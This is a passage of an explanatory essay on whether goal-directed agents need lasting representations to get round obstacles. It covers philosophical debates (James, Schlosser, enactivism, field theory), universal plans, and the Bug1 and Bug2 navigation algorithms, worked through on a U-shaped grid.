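# Goal pursuit past obstacles: whether it needs lasting representations, and how agents replan when their world model fails

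## What does it mean for a representation to persist across an obstacle?

Goal-directed behaviour tends to reach one outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. Examples include a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched and a delivery robot that takes another corridor when it meets a shut door. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what has to happen inside such an agent. It may only respond to what it senses at each moment, or it may carry something that outlasts the obstacle, such as the goal, a record of its progress, a plan, or knowledge of what its actions lead to. The disagreement matters in practice because an agent that carries such things can keep using them after they are out of date.

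A classic statement of the problem is William James's comparison of iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, even though the way around the edge is short. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if a wall blocks him, he climbs it or finds another way. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles rising into an upturned jar lodge against the glass, while a frog in the same position explores until it gets down under the rim and up outside. He summed up this contrast as "the fixed end, the varying means".

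His explanation, the representational account, was that an intelligent agent's idea of the end, which does not exist yet, combines with present conditions to determine what the agent does. The rival account is that the same behaviour comes from stimulus-response rules, which are fixed mappings from what the agent senses now to an action, with no stored information about outcomes. For example, touching brick might make Romeo climb and seeing Juliet might make him walk, and a well-chosen set of such rules could get him over the wall.

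Observing behavior does not easily settle which account is right, as James's own cases show. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off; if that foot has been amputated, the left one often wipes it off instead. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often still escape from under the glass. James reported these results but declined to say what they proved about the frog. Animals with intact brains, meanwhile, can behave like the filings. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* describes a dog that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched pushing against a small wire fence because food lay directly behind it, and explains that the nearness of the food kept the dog from solving the problem. The dog almost certainly had a goal but had trouble holding back the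 direct approach.

### The basic terms

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes the wide sense of "goal-directed" from a narrower one. Researchers in animal cognition often reserve the term for behaviour that stems from an inner representation of the goal. That would settle the present question by definition, so the wide sense is the better starting point, but it has problems too. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined the wide sense by plasticity (the system reaches the goal by different routes and from different starts) and persistence (internal adjustments keep it on course when something pushes it off). He needed a further condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha adds the case of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up, which feedback between fish and stream cannot explain because the stream no longer exists. He thinks an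 inner state representing the endpoint is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common, though he is unsure that it would cover all of them. The growth of an embryo, for instance, might not fit.

A representation is an inner state that stands in for something, that an agent can use when it is not sensing that thing, and that can be wrong. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a looser usage, common in machine learning, in which any inner state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement. This usage leaves no room for error. In their example, a person wearing image-flipping glasses reaches left for an object on the right, yet her visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. To call her visual system's state mistaken, we need some notion of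 what that state is for. Baker and colleagues also distinguish information that an agent could use from information that it does use. If a robot logs every collision on a memory card that its steering program never reads, the log remains after the robot passes an obstacle but does not help explain how the robot got past it.

Drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019) retells the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's story of the "super-sunflower", a simple example of an inner state that stays useful across an obstacle. In Smith's story, an ordinary sunflower follows the sun and stops or droops when a redwood hides it. The super-sunflower keeps turning in the shade at about a quarter of a degree a minute, so after forty minutes it has turned ten degrees and faces roughly the right way when the sun comes out. Its inner state could be wrong if the sun changed pace. Smith regarded this as only a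 forerunner of meaning, since the plant does so little with it.

However, behaviour that continues after its cause has gone is weaker evidence of a representation than it seems. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, imagine someone who has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years and still takes the same curve after it is removed. If no representation guided her while the sideboard was there, removing it cannot have created one. Whether separation from the thing represented is the right test is also disputed. *Representation and “reliable presence”* finds the idea of separation ambiguous and prefers to define representations by their function.

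In engineering, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation or history the agent may be in. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(action | history, task), the probability of each action given the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far. A stimulus-response rule is the special case that ignores all of the history except the latest observation. We therefore can't tell which account is true of an agent just from knowing that it "follows a policy".

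A plan is a sequence or partial order of actions chosen in advance because together they are expected to reach the goal. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, also count policies as plans, but the narrower sense is useful because a plan can run out or break in ways that a policy covering every situation cannot. Making a plan requires some world model, which is information an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly centers its definition on predicting the next state from the current state and an action, though it criticizes the inconsistent use of the term across fields. For example, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the term for an inner representation of the world's state and leave the effects of actions to later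 work. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own position could have a world model in their sense without having any information about what would happen if it turned left.

A model-free learner stores how well each action has worked without predicting its consequences, while a model-based learner stores what each action leads to and uses that to choose. The two can behave identically for a long time, and experimenters tell them apart mainly by changing what an outcome is worth or whether an action still produces it.

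### A grid with a U-shaped wall

A small example illustrates the difference between the accounts. The agent A has to reach the goal G, six cells to the east. The # marks are walls, which form a sideways U that opens towards the agent.

```
. . . . . . .
. . # # # . .
A . . . # . G
. . # # # . .
. . . . . . .
```

The agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. It senses whether each of the four neighbouring cells contains wall, and a compass gives it the direction of the goal. U-shaped barriers are also standard in experiments with animals, according to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*. They are difficult because the way out leads away from the goal. To succeed, an animal must inhibit the direct approach, plan a way round and probably remember a goal it can no longer see, according to *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species*.

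The simplest stimulus-response rule is to go towards the goal. An agent following it makes three moves east, meets the back of the U in column 4 and stays there. Adding "if wall lies ahead, step back" does not help, because the agent steps back to column 3, where nothing lies ahead, and goes in again. In column 3 it senses wall to the north and south and the goal due east, both on the way in and on the way out, so a fixed rule must give the same action both times. Robots that steer by adding up an attraction to the goal and a repulsion from obstacles have a related problem, since the two can cancel in a pocket like this one. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, argued that this method has substantial shortcomings that are inherent to its principle.

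Yet somebody who knows the wall in advance can write a stimulus-response rule that beats it:

- if the goal is due east, go north;
- if the goal is to the south-east, go east, or north if wall lies to the east;
- if the goal is due south, go south.

From A, this rule takes the agent up, along the top row and down to G in ten moves, the fewest possible. The agent stores nothing as it goes. If the wall is removed, the same rule still sends the agent on an unnecessary detour to the north, much like the woman in the hallway, and it takes eight moves instead of six.

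On the representational account, the agent uses a map to compute a route. With a correct map, it also needs ten moves and never enters the pocket. With a map that omits the wall, it enters the pocket and feels wall in column 4, where the map shows open floor. It then adds what it has felt to the map and computes a new route of two moves west, two north, five east and two south. It arrives after fourteen moves, counting the three it took going in. A model-free learner would wander on its first visits but settle on a ten-move route as well after enough of them.

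So a clean ten-move run is compatible with all of these agents. An agent's behavior is more informative when it meets a wall that nobody prepared it for. Even then, the word "representation" is too coarse, because several different things might produce that behavior.

### Four things that may persist

Consider the agent in column 4, about to turn back.

The agent doesn't need to store the **goal** as long as the compass works inside the pocket, because it can read the goal's direction at every step. If the wall blocks the signal, an agent that must still head for G after leaving the pocket has to store where G is. James's Romeo is in this second situation once the wall hides Juliet.

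**Memory of progress** is a record of what the agent has already done or encountered. In this grid, one bit is enough. The agent goes east until it feels the back of the U, then sets the bit. While the bit is set, it goes west as long as it feels a wall to the north and the goal lies due east, and otherwise it follows the three-part rule above. This gets it out of the U and around it in the same fourteen moves as the agent with the map. The bit stands for "I have been to the end of this pocket" and contains no map or route. It can be false, for instance if a faulty sensor set it.

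A stored **plan** would be the list of eleven moves that leads from the pocket to the goal. An agent following the list no longer needs the compass or the map, but it must remember its place in the list. The plan is also brittle, because a single sideways push makes every later move start from the wrong cell.

The last kind of representation is the **world model**, which here consists of the map and the knowledge of what each move does. An agent that keeps its model and its goal doesn't need to keep a plan from one step to the next, because it can compute a new one. Engineers use this approach in model predictive control. As Zhu describes it, the controller computes a whole sequence of actions at each time step, carries out only the first, and then computes again from updated information.

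Whether an agent needs a representation can thus have four answers for a single task, one each for the goal, the plan, the model and the memory of progress. The agent with the compass and the single bit needs memory of progress but no stored goal, plan or model. The predictive controller needs a model and some specification of the goal. People often keep all four and lose them at different times. Ghallab and colleagues describe a traveller from Trento to Canberra whose flight is delayed in Hong Kong and lands in Sydney after the last connection has left. The plan no longer works, but the traveller still has the goal and the progress made, and nearly everything they knew about trains and aeroplanes is still true.

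### Three kinds of trouble

Which representations an agent must keep also depends on what goes wrong. Zhu classifies decision problems by whether the agent can observe the state of the world and whether it knows the dynamics (how actions change that state). Three kinds of trouble correspond to these distinctions.

A policy can already cover a disturbance. Suppose a gust blows the agent from its starting cell to the one north of it. The three-part rule has an entry for that situation (goal to the south-east, so go east), and the agent follows it without detecting the gust. Control engineers design for this case. A standard controller sets each correction to minus a fixed gain times the present deviation, whatever caused it. With a gain of one half, and corrections that take full effect, a robot eight centimetres off its line is four off after one step, then two, then one.

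An agent can be surprised because it is wrong about the present state, even when it is right about what its actions do. Suppose it is in column 2 of the middle row and tries to move east, and its model correctly includes a one-in-five chance that the wheels slip. It should expect to be in column 3 with probability 0.8 and still in column 2 with probability 0.2. It should feel walls on both sides in column 3 and none in column 2. It feels none, and its sense of touch is right nine times in ten. Multiplying each position's probability by the chance of feeling no walls there gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for column 3 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for column 2. Dividing each by their sum gives about 31 per cent for column 3 and 69 per cent for column 2. The agent has probably not moved, and should try again. Engineers call this cycle of predicting and then correcting "filtering", and it doesn't change the world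 model.

An agent that knows where it is and replans after every step can still get stuck if it has a false belief about what its actions do. For example, a repair might cross two wires, so that the command "north" moves the agent south and "south" moves it north. From column 2 of the middle row, the agent commands "north" to go round the top and ends up one row down. It correctly works out its new position, from which the way round the bottom is shorter, so it commands "south" and returns to where it started. It will keep moving between these two cells until its model changes. It can get a better model by fitting one to its record of commands and results. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) lists the failure of an action among the reasons a working system may have to change its model.

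A single observation may not show which kind of problem the agent has. When the agent with the faulty map feels a wall in column 4, it may be somewhere other than it thought. If it is where it thought, its error can be classified in two ways. If the designer counts the contents of every cell as part of the world's state, the agent was wrong about the state. Zhu treats the layout as part of the environment, which stays fixed during a task and helps determine where each move leads. On that reading, the agent was wrong about what "east" does in column 4. The choice is partly bookkeeping, but it affects how much the agent should revise. Marking one cell as wall leaves the rest of the map unchanged, whereas an agent that has found "east" unreliable in one column has some reason to doubt it in the others.

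## Can an agent pursue a goal without representing it?

People who answer yes generally think the world can direct an agent, as long as the agent keeps responding to it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave an influential engineering version of this view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the agent stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement leads to no particular final condition. They had in mind negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far off the agent is and the agent acts to reduce that error. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where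 an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and follows a ship by turning towards the side where the ship sounds louder. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the ship sounds louder on one side and the torpedo turns back towards it. The torpedo keeps no record of where the ship is or of the course it was on.

Feedback can also make an agent miss when its corrections are too large. Suppose the earlier robot, eight centimetres off its line, corrected by two and a half times its deviation each time instead of by half. It would end up twelve centimetres off on the other side, then eighteen, then twenty-seven. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

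Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished an amoeba, which follows a source, from a cat, which runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. The cat is harder to explain without representations, because no signal comes from a place the mouse has not reached. They deliberately left the agent's inner organisation out of their analysis, so it does not rule out that something inside the cat represents the mouse's path.

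### Letting the world do the directing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to building robots, an approach he defended in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). One of his robots had three layers of control. The lowest made it avoid objects, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places and correct for the detours that the lowest layer caused. The robot had no central map or planner, but to correct for a detour, the third layer had to retain some information about where the robot had been heading.

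Brooks's position was milder than the title of his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests. A later historical study with the same title quotes his reply to critics who thought he had banned all representations. He accepted partial models of the world, but rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional AI schemes in which every object in the world has its own counterpart in the machine.

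Field theory, which the biologist Daniel McShea developed with several colleagues, is more general and covers animals, embryos and even balls. According to Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, every goal-directed entity is directed by an external field, a physical structure that surrounds the entity and can influence it wherever it goes. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched follows the earth's magnetic field. Because the field is present wherever the turtle goes, the turtle can reach the beach by many routes and recover from deviations. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their balls straight away from the dung pile, and they became disoriented when experimenters blocked their view of the sky. Nerves and muscles steer the animal, but Babcock and McShea hold that only the field gives direction. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) concludes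 that goal-directedness doesn't require intentionality, the philosophers' term for a state being about something.

The beetle experiment shows that beetles need the sky, but they may also need an inner state. Turtles are a clearer case, because those from different beaches live in the same magnetic field. If each returns to its own beach, the difference must lie in the turtles. Whatever inner state picks out a turtle's own beach is a good candidate for a representation of its goal.

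In field theory, a field has to be outside the thing it guides, but it can still be inside the organism, and Babcock and McShea count wants and intentions among the possible fields. A person crossing a city to keep an appointment could therefore have an inner guide, though the theory leaves open whether that guide represents anything. Babcock and McShea also accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is minimally goal-directed. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of field theory, groups it with views that explain the goals of living things by phenomena that involve no norms. The ball illustrates why this might be a problem, since it has not made a mistake if it gets stuck halfway down.

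### Goals that an agent never reaches

Some philosophers distinguish explicit goal-directedness, which involves a representation of the goal, from implicit goal-directedness, which is purely causal. An agent has an implicit goal if its responses reliably bring about some outcome even when conditions vary. A chicken pecking at grain qualifies because its beak lands on the grain wherever the grain lies. A clockwork chicken that always pecks the same spot does not, although the two would look alike if the grain happened to be at that spot. A biologist can establish this kind of goal-directedness by moving the grain, without knowing anything about the chicken's brain.

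It is hard to say what an agent's goal is when the agent fails to reach it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If we go only by what the cat does, we can't tell whether it is after a mouse or a bird. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways to define the goal by what the cat would do, for example if a mouse appeared, either have counterexamples or become empty. He explores the alternative that being goal-directed is a real disposition of the cat that we cannot reduce to anything simpler. A disposition doesn't have to be a representation, though, and failure alone doesn't show that the cat represents its goal. Impossible goals are stronger evidence of representation. Nothing an inventor does would bring a perpetual-motion machine any closer, so it is hard to see what could make that machine the goal except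 some representation of it.

Failure is also central to enactivism, which explains cognition by an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are temporary attractors which the agent's own activity reshapes, as a ball rolling over an elastic blanket changes the slopes that guide it. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move from a range of starting points. Barandiaran and Rama argue that being an attractor isn't enough to make a state a goal, because the ultimate goal of every living thing would then be to die, and an agent could never fail, since wherever it ended up would count as its goal.

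Barandiaran and Rama also require the goal to shape the agent's behaviour from the start. The agent has to be able to compensate for small disturbances and change its strategy in response to larger ones, for example by taking another street when the road to the shop is blocked. Success or failure must also affect what it does next. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale looks in the fridge, then the pantry, then a nearby shop and finally a café, and stops looking after finding some. A robot that halts at the end of its instructions does not qualify, because the outcome does not affect what it does next. In their view, none of the constraints that guide such behaviour has to be explicitly encoded.

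They apply this account to an error infants make at around eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B in full view, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. The psychologist Jean Piaget explained the error in terms of the infant's representations, while later researchers attributed it to the dynamics of looking, reaching and bodily memory. Infants make the error more often after more trials at A, and they do much better if they stand rather than sit for the trials at B. The effect of posture is good evidence for the bodily explanation, since standing up should not change what an infant believes about the toy. But infants don't reliably make the error when they only have to look for the toy, which suggests that some inner state keeps track of it and that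 a habit of reaching overrides this state.

Barandiaran and Rama's requirements do not by themselves settle whether an agent can pursue a goal without representing it. The two writers note that behaviourists could describe what the agent stands ready to do as dispositions, and cognitivists could describe it as representations of possible futures. They prefer to describe it as a field of tensions, but that view needs separate support.

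### A response for every situation

Automated planning offers a more exact version of the argument that an agent can pursue a goal without representing it. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a planner a goal condition but no fixed starting point, and having it specify a reaction for each situation it anticipates. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines the result, a universal plan, as a function from states to actions, and connects this approach with the stimulus-response principle. If the agent's sensors identify the state, the agent only has to look up the action for that state, perform it, and sense again. The universal plan is therefore formally a stimulus-response table, even when the behaviour it produces is clever.

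Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with a door to the north and another to the south. It looks up its action in a table, which has it go north if the north door is open, go south if only the south door is open, and wait if both are shut. If somebody shuts the north door as the robot approaches, a different row applies, and the robot can follow it without detecting that anything unexpected has happened. The table has a row for each obstacle the designer foresaw, and the robot gets past these obstacles as long as the actions in the rows lead to the goal.

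The robot's destination appears nowhere in this table. A table for delivering to the next room along would have the same rows with some different actions. But the planner did use the goal, and information about what the actions do, when it filled in the table. A universal plan shows that an agent can run without representing its goal, but something may still have had to represent the goal in order to build the agent. Evolution or trial and error might do the same job without representing anything. (A recent theorem bears on whether a policy that succeeds at many different goals must itself encode a world model.)

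The approach works only if the sensors distinguish every pair of situations that need different actions. The agent caught in the U-shaped pocket could not distinguish them without some memory, and researchers have worked out how much memory various obstacles require. The table can also become too large. If the compass in that grid distinguishes eight directions, the full table for the compass and four wall sensors has 128 rows. Adding twenty on-off sensors would increase that to about 134 million.

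In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that shorthand will not generally solve this problem. He imagined storing the plan as a circuit of two-input gates. With *n* independent on-off sensors and *a* on-off actuators, there are 2^*n* situations and 2^*a* possible responses to each, so there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) universal plans. The number of circuits with *g* gates is at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*), since each gate is one of 16 types and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections starts at a gate or a sensor. For twenty sensors and one actuator, there are 2^1,048,576 plans, but a thousand gates can form only about 2^24,000 circuits. It takes about 31,000 gates to have enough circuits for all the plans, and each extra sensor nearly doubles that number.

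This argument is about typical tables, but the tables people want may be unusually regular. The three-line rule for the grid, for instance, replaced many rows. Ginsberg's example of a hard problem was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 possible arrangements. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to his article, describes a system called Blockhead that solves this problem efficiently. Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution because it relied on special sensors that reported, among other things, which block to move first. If a sensor has to compute that, the system is still planning, but as part of perception.

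Later work made the limit more precise. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) defined three standards for how completely a universal plan must solve planning problems. They proved that a plan whose size and running time grow only polynomially (roughly, at a manageable rate) cannot meet even the weakest standard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* adds that the problem becomes trivial if we drop the restriction on either size or running time. For example, a small program with unlimited time could do ordinary planning, computing a new plan whenever the agent consulted it.

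Ginsberg worried about unlikely obstacles, though he did not deny that an agent can prepare for all the reasonably likely ones. Suppose you are stacking blocks and a baby keeps moving the first one while you fetch the second. After a few rounds, you might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice depends on many things, including whose baby it is, and nobody is likely to have listed them all in advance.

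### Tasks that concern the absent or the abstract

One argument that an agent must represent its goal comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio. They argued in 1994 that the usual examples of behaviour without representations are not "representation-hungry", because the surroundings supply everything the agent needs to respond to. They identified two kinds of task that are. One involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as a job you are thinking of applying for. The other involves things that belong together only under some abstract description, as valuable objects do although they may share no colour, shape or smell. In both cases, they thought, something in the agent has to stand in for what the senses do not provide.

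Degenaar and Myin replied that neither kind of task makes representations necessary. They suggested that we might imagine an absent thing by re-enacting and rearranging past perceptions of it, and that perception itself might not involve representations. They granted that many different stimuli lead to a single neural state when we think about abstract categories, but denied that this makes the state a representation. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, finds the first reply incomplete because thinking about what is absent also includes hypothetical reasoning and deliberation about the future, which Degenaar and Myin did not explain. He grants both points for the sake of argument, but claims that planning still requires representations.

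### The argument from planning

Schlosser's argument has four premises:

1. People form intentions that they carry out later, in changed circumstances, and often work out the details along the way.
2. This involves more than thinking about absent or abstract things.
3. Some inner state must connect the earlier decision to the later actions.
4. None of the non-representational explanations now on offer can account for that connection.

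Schlosser concludes that representations are the best explanation of planning because they are the only plausible one. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove that no other explanation is possible, but he thinks Degenaar and Myin set the wrong standard when they asked whether representations are strictly necessary.

The first premise is hard to deny. Schlosser defends the second by pointing out that people deliberate about the future in the present, whereas planning includes carrying out the decision later. This seems right, although the two abilities are closely related. If someone could explain how a far-off holiday guides your thinking today without appealing to representations, they would have made a good start on explaining how it guides your packing in April.

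The third premise needs care because people also leave parts of their plans outside their heads, for example in calendars or in a suitcase by the door. But people carry out many plans without such props, and a calendar is useless to someone who can no longer act on it. Schlosser also argues that an agent's link to its surroundings can't hold the plan because it changes too much between the decision and the action. This supports the claim that something inside the agent lasts, but it does not yet show that it is a representation, since the woman who still walked round the missing sideboard also had a lasting inner state.

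The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Schlosser supports by going through the alternatives. Opportunities for action that we perceive directly can explain how we respond to what is in front of us, but not why we stick to last month's decision. Re-enacting the original deliberation would explain that, but people who get up early to catch a plane don't need to remind themselves why they are travelling. Habits cannot explain plans that are new to the agent, such as doing a first master's degree. Some enactivists appeal to skills that people first practise with others and later internalise, as children count on their fingers before they count in their heads. In Schlosser's view, such a skill could only become a representation or a disposition to behave in certain ways once it is internal.

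Dispositions are therefore the most serious alternative. Schlosser concedes that deciding to invite a friend to dinner when you next see her might just be acquiring a disposition to do so. His counterexample is an intention to go somewhere with beautiful beaches in April. This doesn't specify an action, so he argues that there is no behaviour for you to be disposed towards yet. A critic could reply that you acquire a disposition to make further decisions, such as comparing flights when you have a free evening. But you would also need dispositions for what to do if the flights are full, if your passport has expired or if a friend wants to come along. Spelled out in advance, these would amount to a universal plan, with the growth in size that Ginsberg described, and you would have to acquire all of it when you decide. More plausibly, you acquire one compact state, close to what Schlosser means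 by an intention, which combines with what you know to produce the right response when you need it.

Schlosser complained that his opponents had not even sketched an explanation of planning. Barandiaran and Rama have since offered an account in which goals contain further goals, with alternative ways of reaching each, and the search for ginger ale continues from one building to another. Schlosser had considered a simpler proposal of this kind, on which intentions are attractors. He replied that an attractor with abstract content, subgoals of its own and enough stability to survive a change of surroundings would be a representation in "a very strong sense". Barandiaran and Rama give an example that seems to support him, of a musician who still trains with the dream of playing in a concert hall that no longer exists. They locate the attractor in the musician's ongoing relationship with the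 environment, but the hall is gone, so much of what sustains the goal must be in the musician.

Schlosser also argues against the more modest position that planning needs representations but skilled activity does not. Plans guide skilled activity, as when someone drives to the airport, so he thinks that explaining the driving also involves representations. His opponents have a better answer here. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees because guests are coming, we need their intention to explain the setting, but not to explain how the thermostat keeps the room at that temperature. Similarly, a plan could explain why someone is driving to the airport while feedback explains how the car stays in its lane. Schlosser would object that plans also guide and modify an activity while it is under way. They often do, but his argument doesn't settle how much of the activity's detail they guide,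 which is an empirical question.

### How much an inner state must do

Both sides accept that some of an agent's inner states last and affect its behaviour. They disagree about what else makes such a state a representation. Schlosser requires an inner stand-in that is about something and can initiate and guide action, though he admits that "about" needs explaining as much as "representation" does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who defended the modest position, allowed that one could call attractors representations, but only in a very weak sense.

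The definition given earlier requires that a representation can be wrong. Under that definition, the single bit stored by the agent in the grid is a representation. The torpedo doesn't represent the ship's position, because it has no inner state that stands in for it. The thermostat's setting is a borderline case. It lasts, and it specifies a temperature that the room may not have, but it is unclear what would make the setting mistaken. A stricter definition could exclude the single bit, but the agent would still take the same route.

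The choice matters more for states that have many uses. Suppose you plan to fly on Saturday and hear that the airport will be closed. You might book a train, set your alarm earlier and tell your host when to expect you, although you have never dealt with a closed airport. The simplest explanation is that the same inner state combines with the news to produce all three actions. If each action came from a separate response, each response would have to change separately. An enactivist could accept this and still prefer to speak of a field of tensions. The disagreement with Schlosser would then be mostly about words, unless the field led to different predictions, such as that an infant's posture should affect where it looks for a toy.

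## How much memory does it take to get round an unknown obstacle?

One bit of memory was enough to get an agent out of the U-shaped pocket in the grid, but the bit's designer already knew the shape of the wall. An agent needs a more general method for unknown walls. The obvious one is to follow any wall it touches until the way to the goal is clear, then head for the goal again.

This rule fails in the same pocket, much as stepping back from the wall did. When the agent follows the wall from the back of the U, it moves one cell west to column 3. The way to the goal counts as free there, so the agent goes back in and moves between the two cells forever.

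Remembering even one number helps. The agent first touches the back of the U three cells from the goal. If it stores that distance and follows the wall until it is closer to the goal than that, it won't turn round in column 3, which is four cells from the goal, and will follow the wall out of the pocket.

### Bug1 and Bug2

In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) used comparisons of this kind in two procedures that provably work for obstacles of almost any shape. Their robot is a point on a plane. It has access to its own coordinates and the target's, detects an obstacle only by touching it, and can store a few numbers. Each obstacle has a closed boundary of finite length, no two obstacles touch, and only finitely many lie within any given distance. Because the robot moves on a plane, it can only go left or right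 along the edge of an obstacle it touches, so it may as well always go left. A hit point is where the robot runs into an obstacle, and a leave point is where it sets off for the target again.

Bug1 works as follows:

1. Go straight towards the target. On touching an obstacle, store the hit point.
2. Follow the boundary all the way round to the hit point, keeping a record of the point closest to the target so far.
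3. Take the shorter way along the boundary to that closest point. If the straight line from there to the target leads into the same obstacle, stop, because the target is unreachable. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The robot finds the shorter way back to the closest point by measuring how far it has walked along the boundary since the hit point and since the closest point. If the whole circuit is 12 metres and the robot passed the closest point 5 metres before the end, it should turn back and walk 5 metres rather than carry on for 7.

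Bug1 cannot loop forever. It leaves each obstacle at the obstacle's closest point to the target, which is nearer than the point where it hit the obstacle, and then moves nearer still, so it never touches that obstacle again. All its hit points therefore lie within the starting distance of the target. Only finitely many obstacles reach into that area, so it eventually runs out of obstacles to hit.

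The test in step 3 is just as reliable. Suppose the line from the closest point leads into the obstacle but the target is outside. The line would then have to cross the boundary again at a point nearer to the target, which contradicts the choice of the closest point. So the obstacle must enclose either the target or the robot.

Bug2 is less thorough:

1. Go along the straight line from the start to the target. On touching an obstacle, store the hit point.
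2. Follow the boundary until it meets that line again, at a point that is nearer to the target than the hit point and from which the line does not lead straight back into the obstacle. Leave there and go back to step 1. If the robot returns to the hit point without having found such a place, the target is unreachable.

This robot has to store the line from start to target and the latest hit point, where it last ran into an obstacle. It can't go on forever, because each new hit point is nearer to the target than the last and the obstacles cross the line only a finite number of times.

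In the grid, Bug2 touches the back of the U and follows the wall out of the pocket. It is on the start-goal line in columns 3 and 2, but both points are further from the goal than where it hit the wall, so it keeps following the wall and leaves it in column 6. It reaches the goal in fourteen moves, the same number as the agent that corrected its map. Bug1 takes thirty-four because it goes all the way round the U before heading for the goal.

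### How far the robot may have to walk

Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that every method with this little information must sometimes take a long path. In their proof, they choose the obstacle's final shape after the robot has moved. The robot starts at the closed end of a long, narrow corridor whose open end faces away from the target. It walks to the target by whatever method it uses, and they then delete every stretch of wall it did not touch. Since the robot feels only what it touches, it would have taken the same path without those stretches.

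If the agent follows one wall for the full length *L* of the corridor and then comes back outside, it walks about 2*L* more than the direct distance. The wall it touches has a perimeter of 2*L*, counting both faces. Other ways out add at least as much distance relative to the perimeter of the walls touched. So for any method and any δ > 0, some scene forces a path of at least *D* + *p* − δ, where *D* is the distance from start to target and *p* is the total perimeter of the obstacles within distance *D* of the target.

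Bug1's straight stretches add up to at most *D*. It walks round each obstacle once and then at most half-way round again, so its path is at most *D* + 1.5*p*. Bug2 may return to an obstacle it has already left, because the start-target line can lead it into another part of the same obstacle. If that line crosses an obstacle's boundary *n* times, Bug2 passes any point of the boundary at most *n*/2 times, so with one obstacle its path is at most *D* + *np*/2.

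For a distance of 10 and a single obstacle of perimeter 12, the limits are:

| | Formula | 2 crossings | 10 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case that no method can avoid | *D* + *p* | 22 | 22 |
| Longest path with Bug1 | *D* + 1.5*p* | 28 | 28 |
| Longest path with Bug2 | *D* + *np*/2 | 22 | 70 |

Bug2 can come near 70 only if the start or the target lies inside the obstacle's convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched round it. If both lie outside, Bug2 passes each point of the boundary at most once, and its limit stays at 22 even with ten crossings. Lumelsky and Stepanov therefore offered a third procedure, BugM1, which behaves like Bug2 until it detects signs of a difficult layout and then makes Bug1's full circuit. BugM1 never passes any point of the boundary more than three times.

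These guarantees assume that the robot moves in two dimensions and that its stored numbers are accurate. In three dimensions, there are infinitely many ways past an obstacle instead of two, so the robot cannot try them all by following the boundary. If its wheels slip while it follows a boundary, its position estimate drifts, and it may not recognise the hit point when it returns.

The robot also relies heavily on sensing where the target is. Bug1 can work without coordinates if it can measure the target's distance and direction, but distance and direction relative to a fixed north already give the robot's position in polar coordinates (LaValle, 2020, *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments*).

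### Mazes, counters and pebbles

A robot that stores coordinates has to store more digits in a larger area. Computer scientists have asked whether some fixed amount of memory would be enough for mazes of every size. They model the robot as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of inner states. Ilcinkas (2004), in *Graph Exploration by Automata*, describes the usual setting as a chessboard with some squares blocked, on which the robot can tell north, south, east and west apart. The robot has no information about where the goal is, so it has to search the whole maze.

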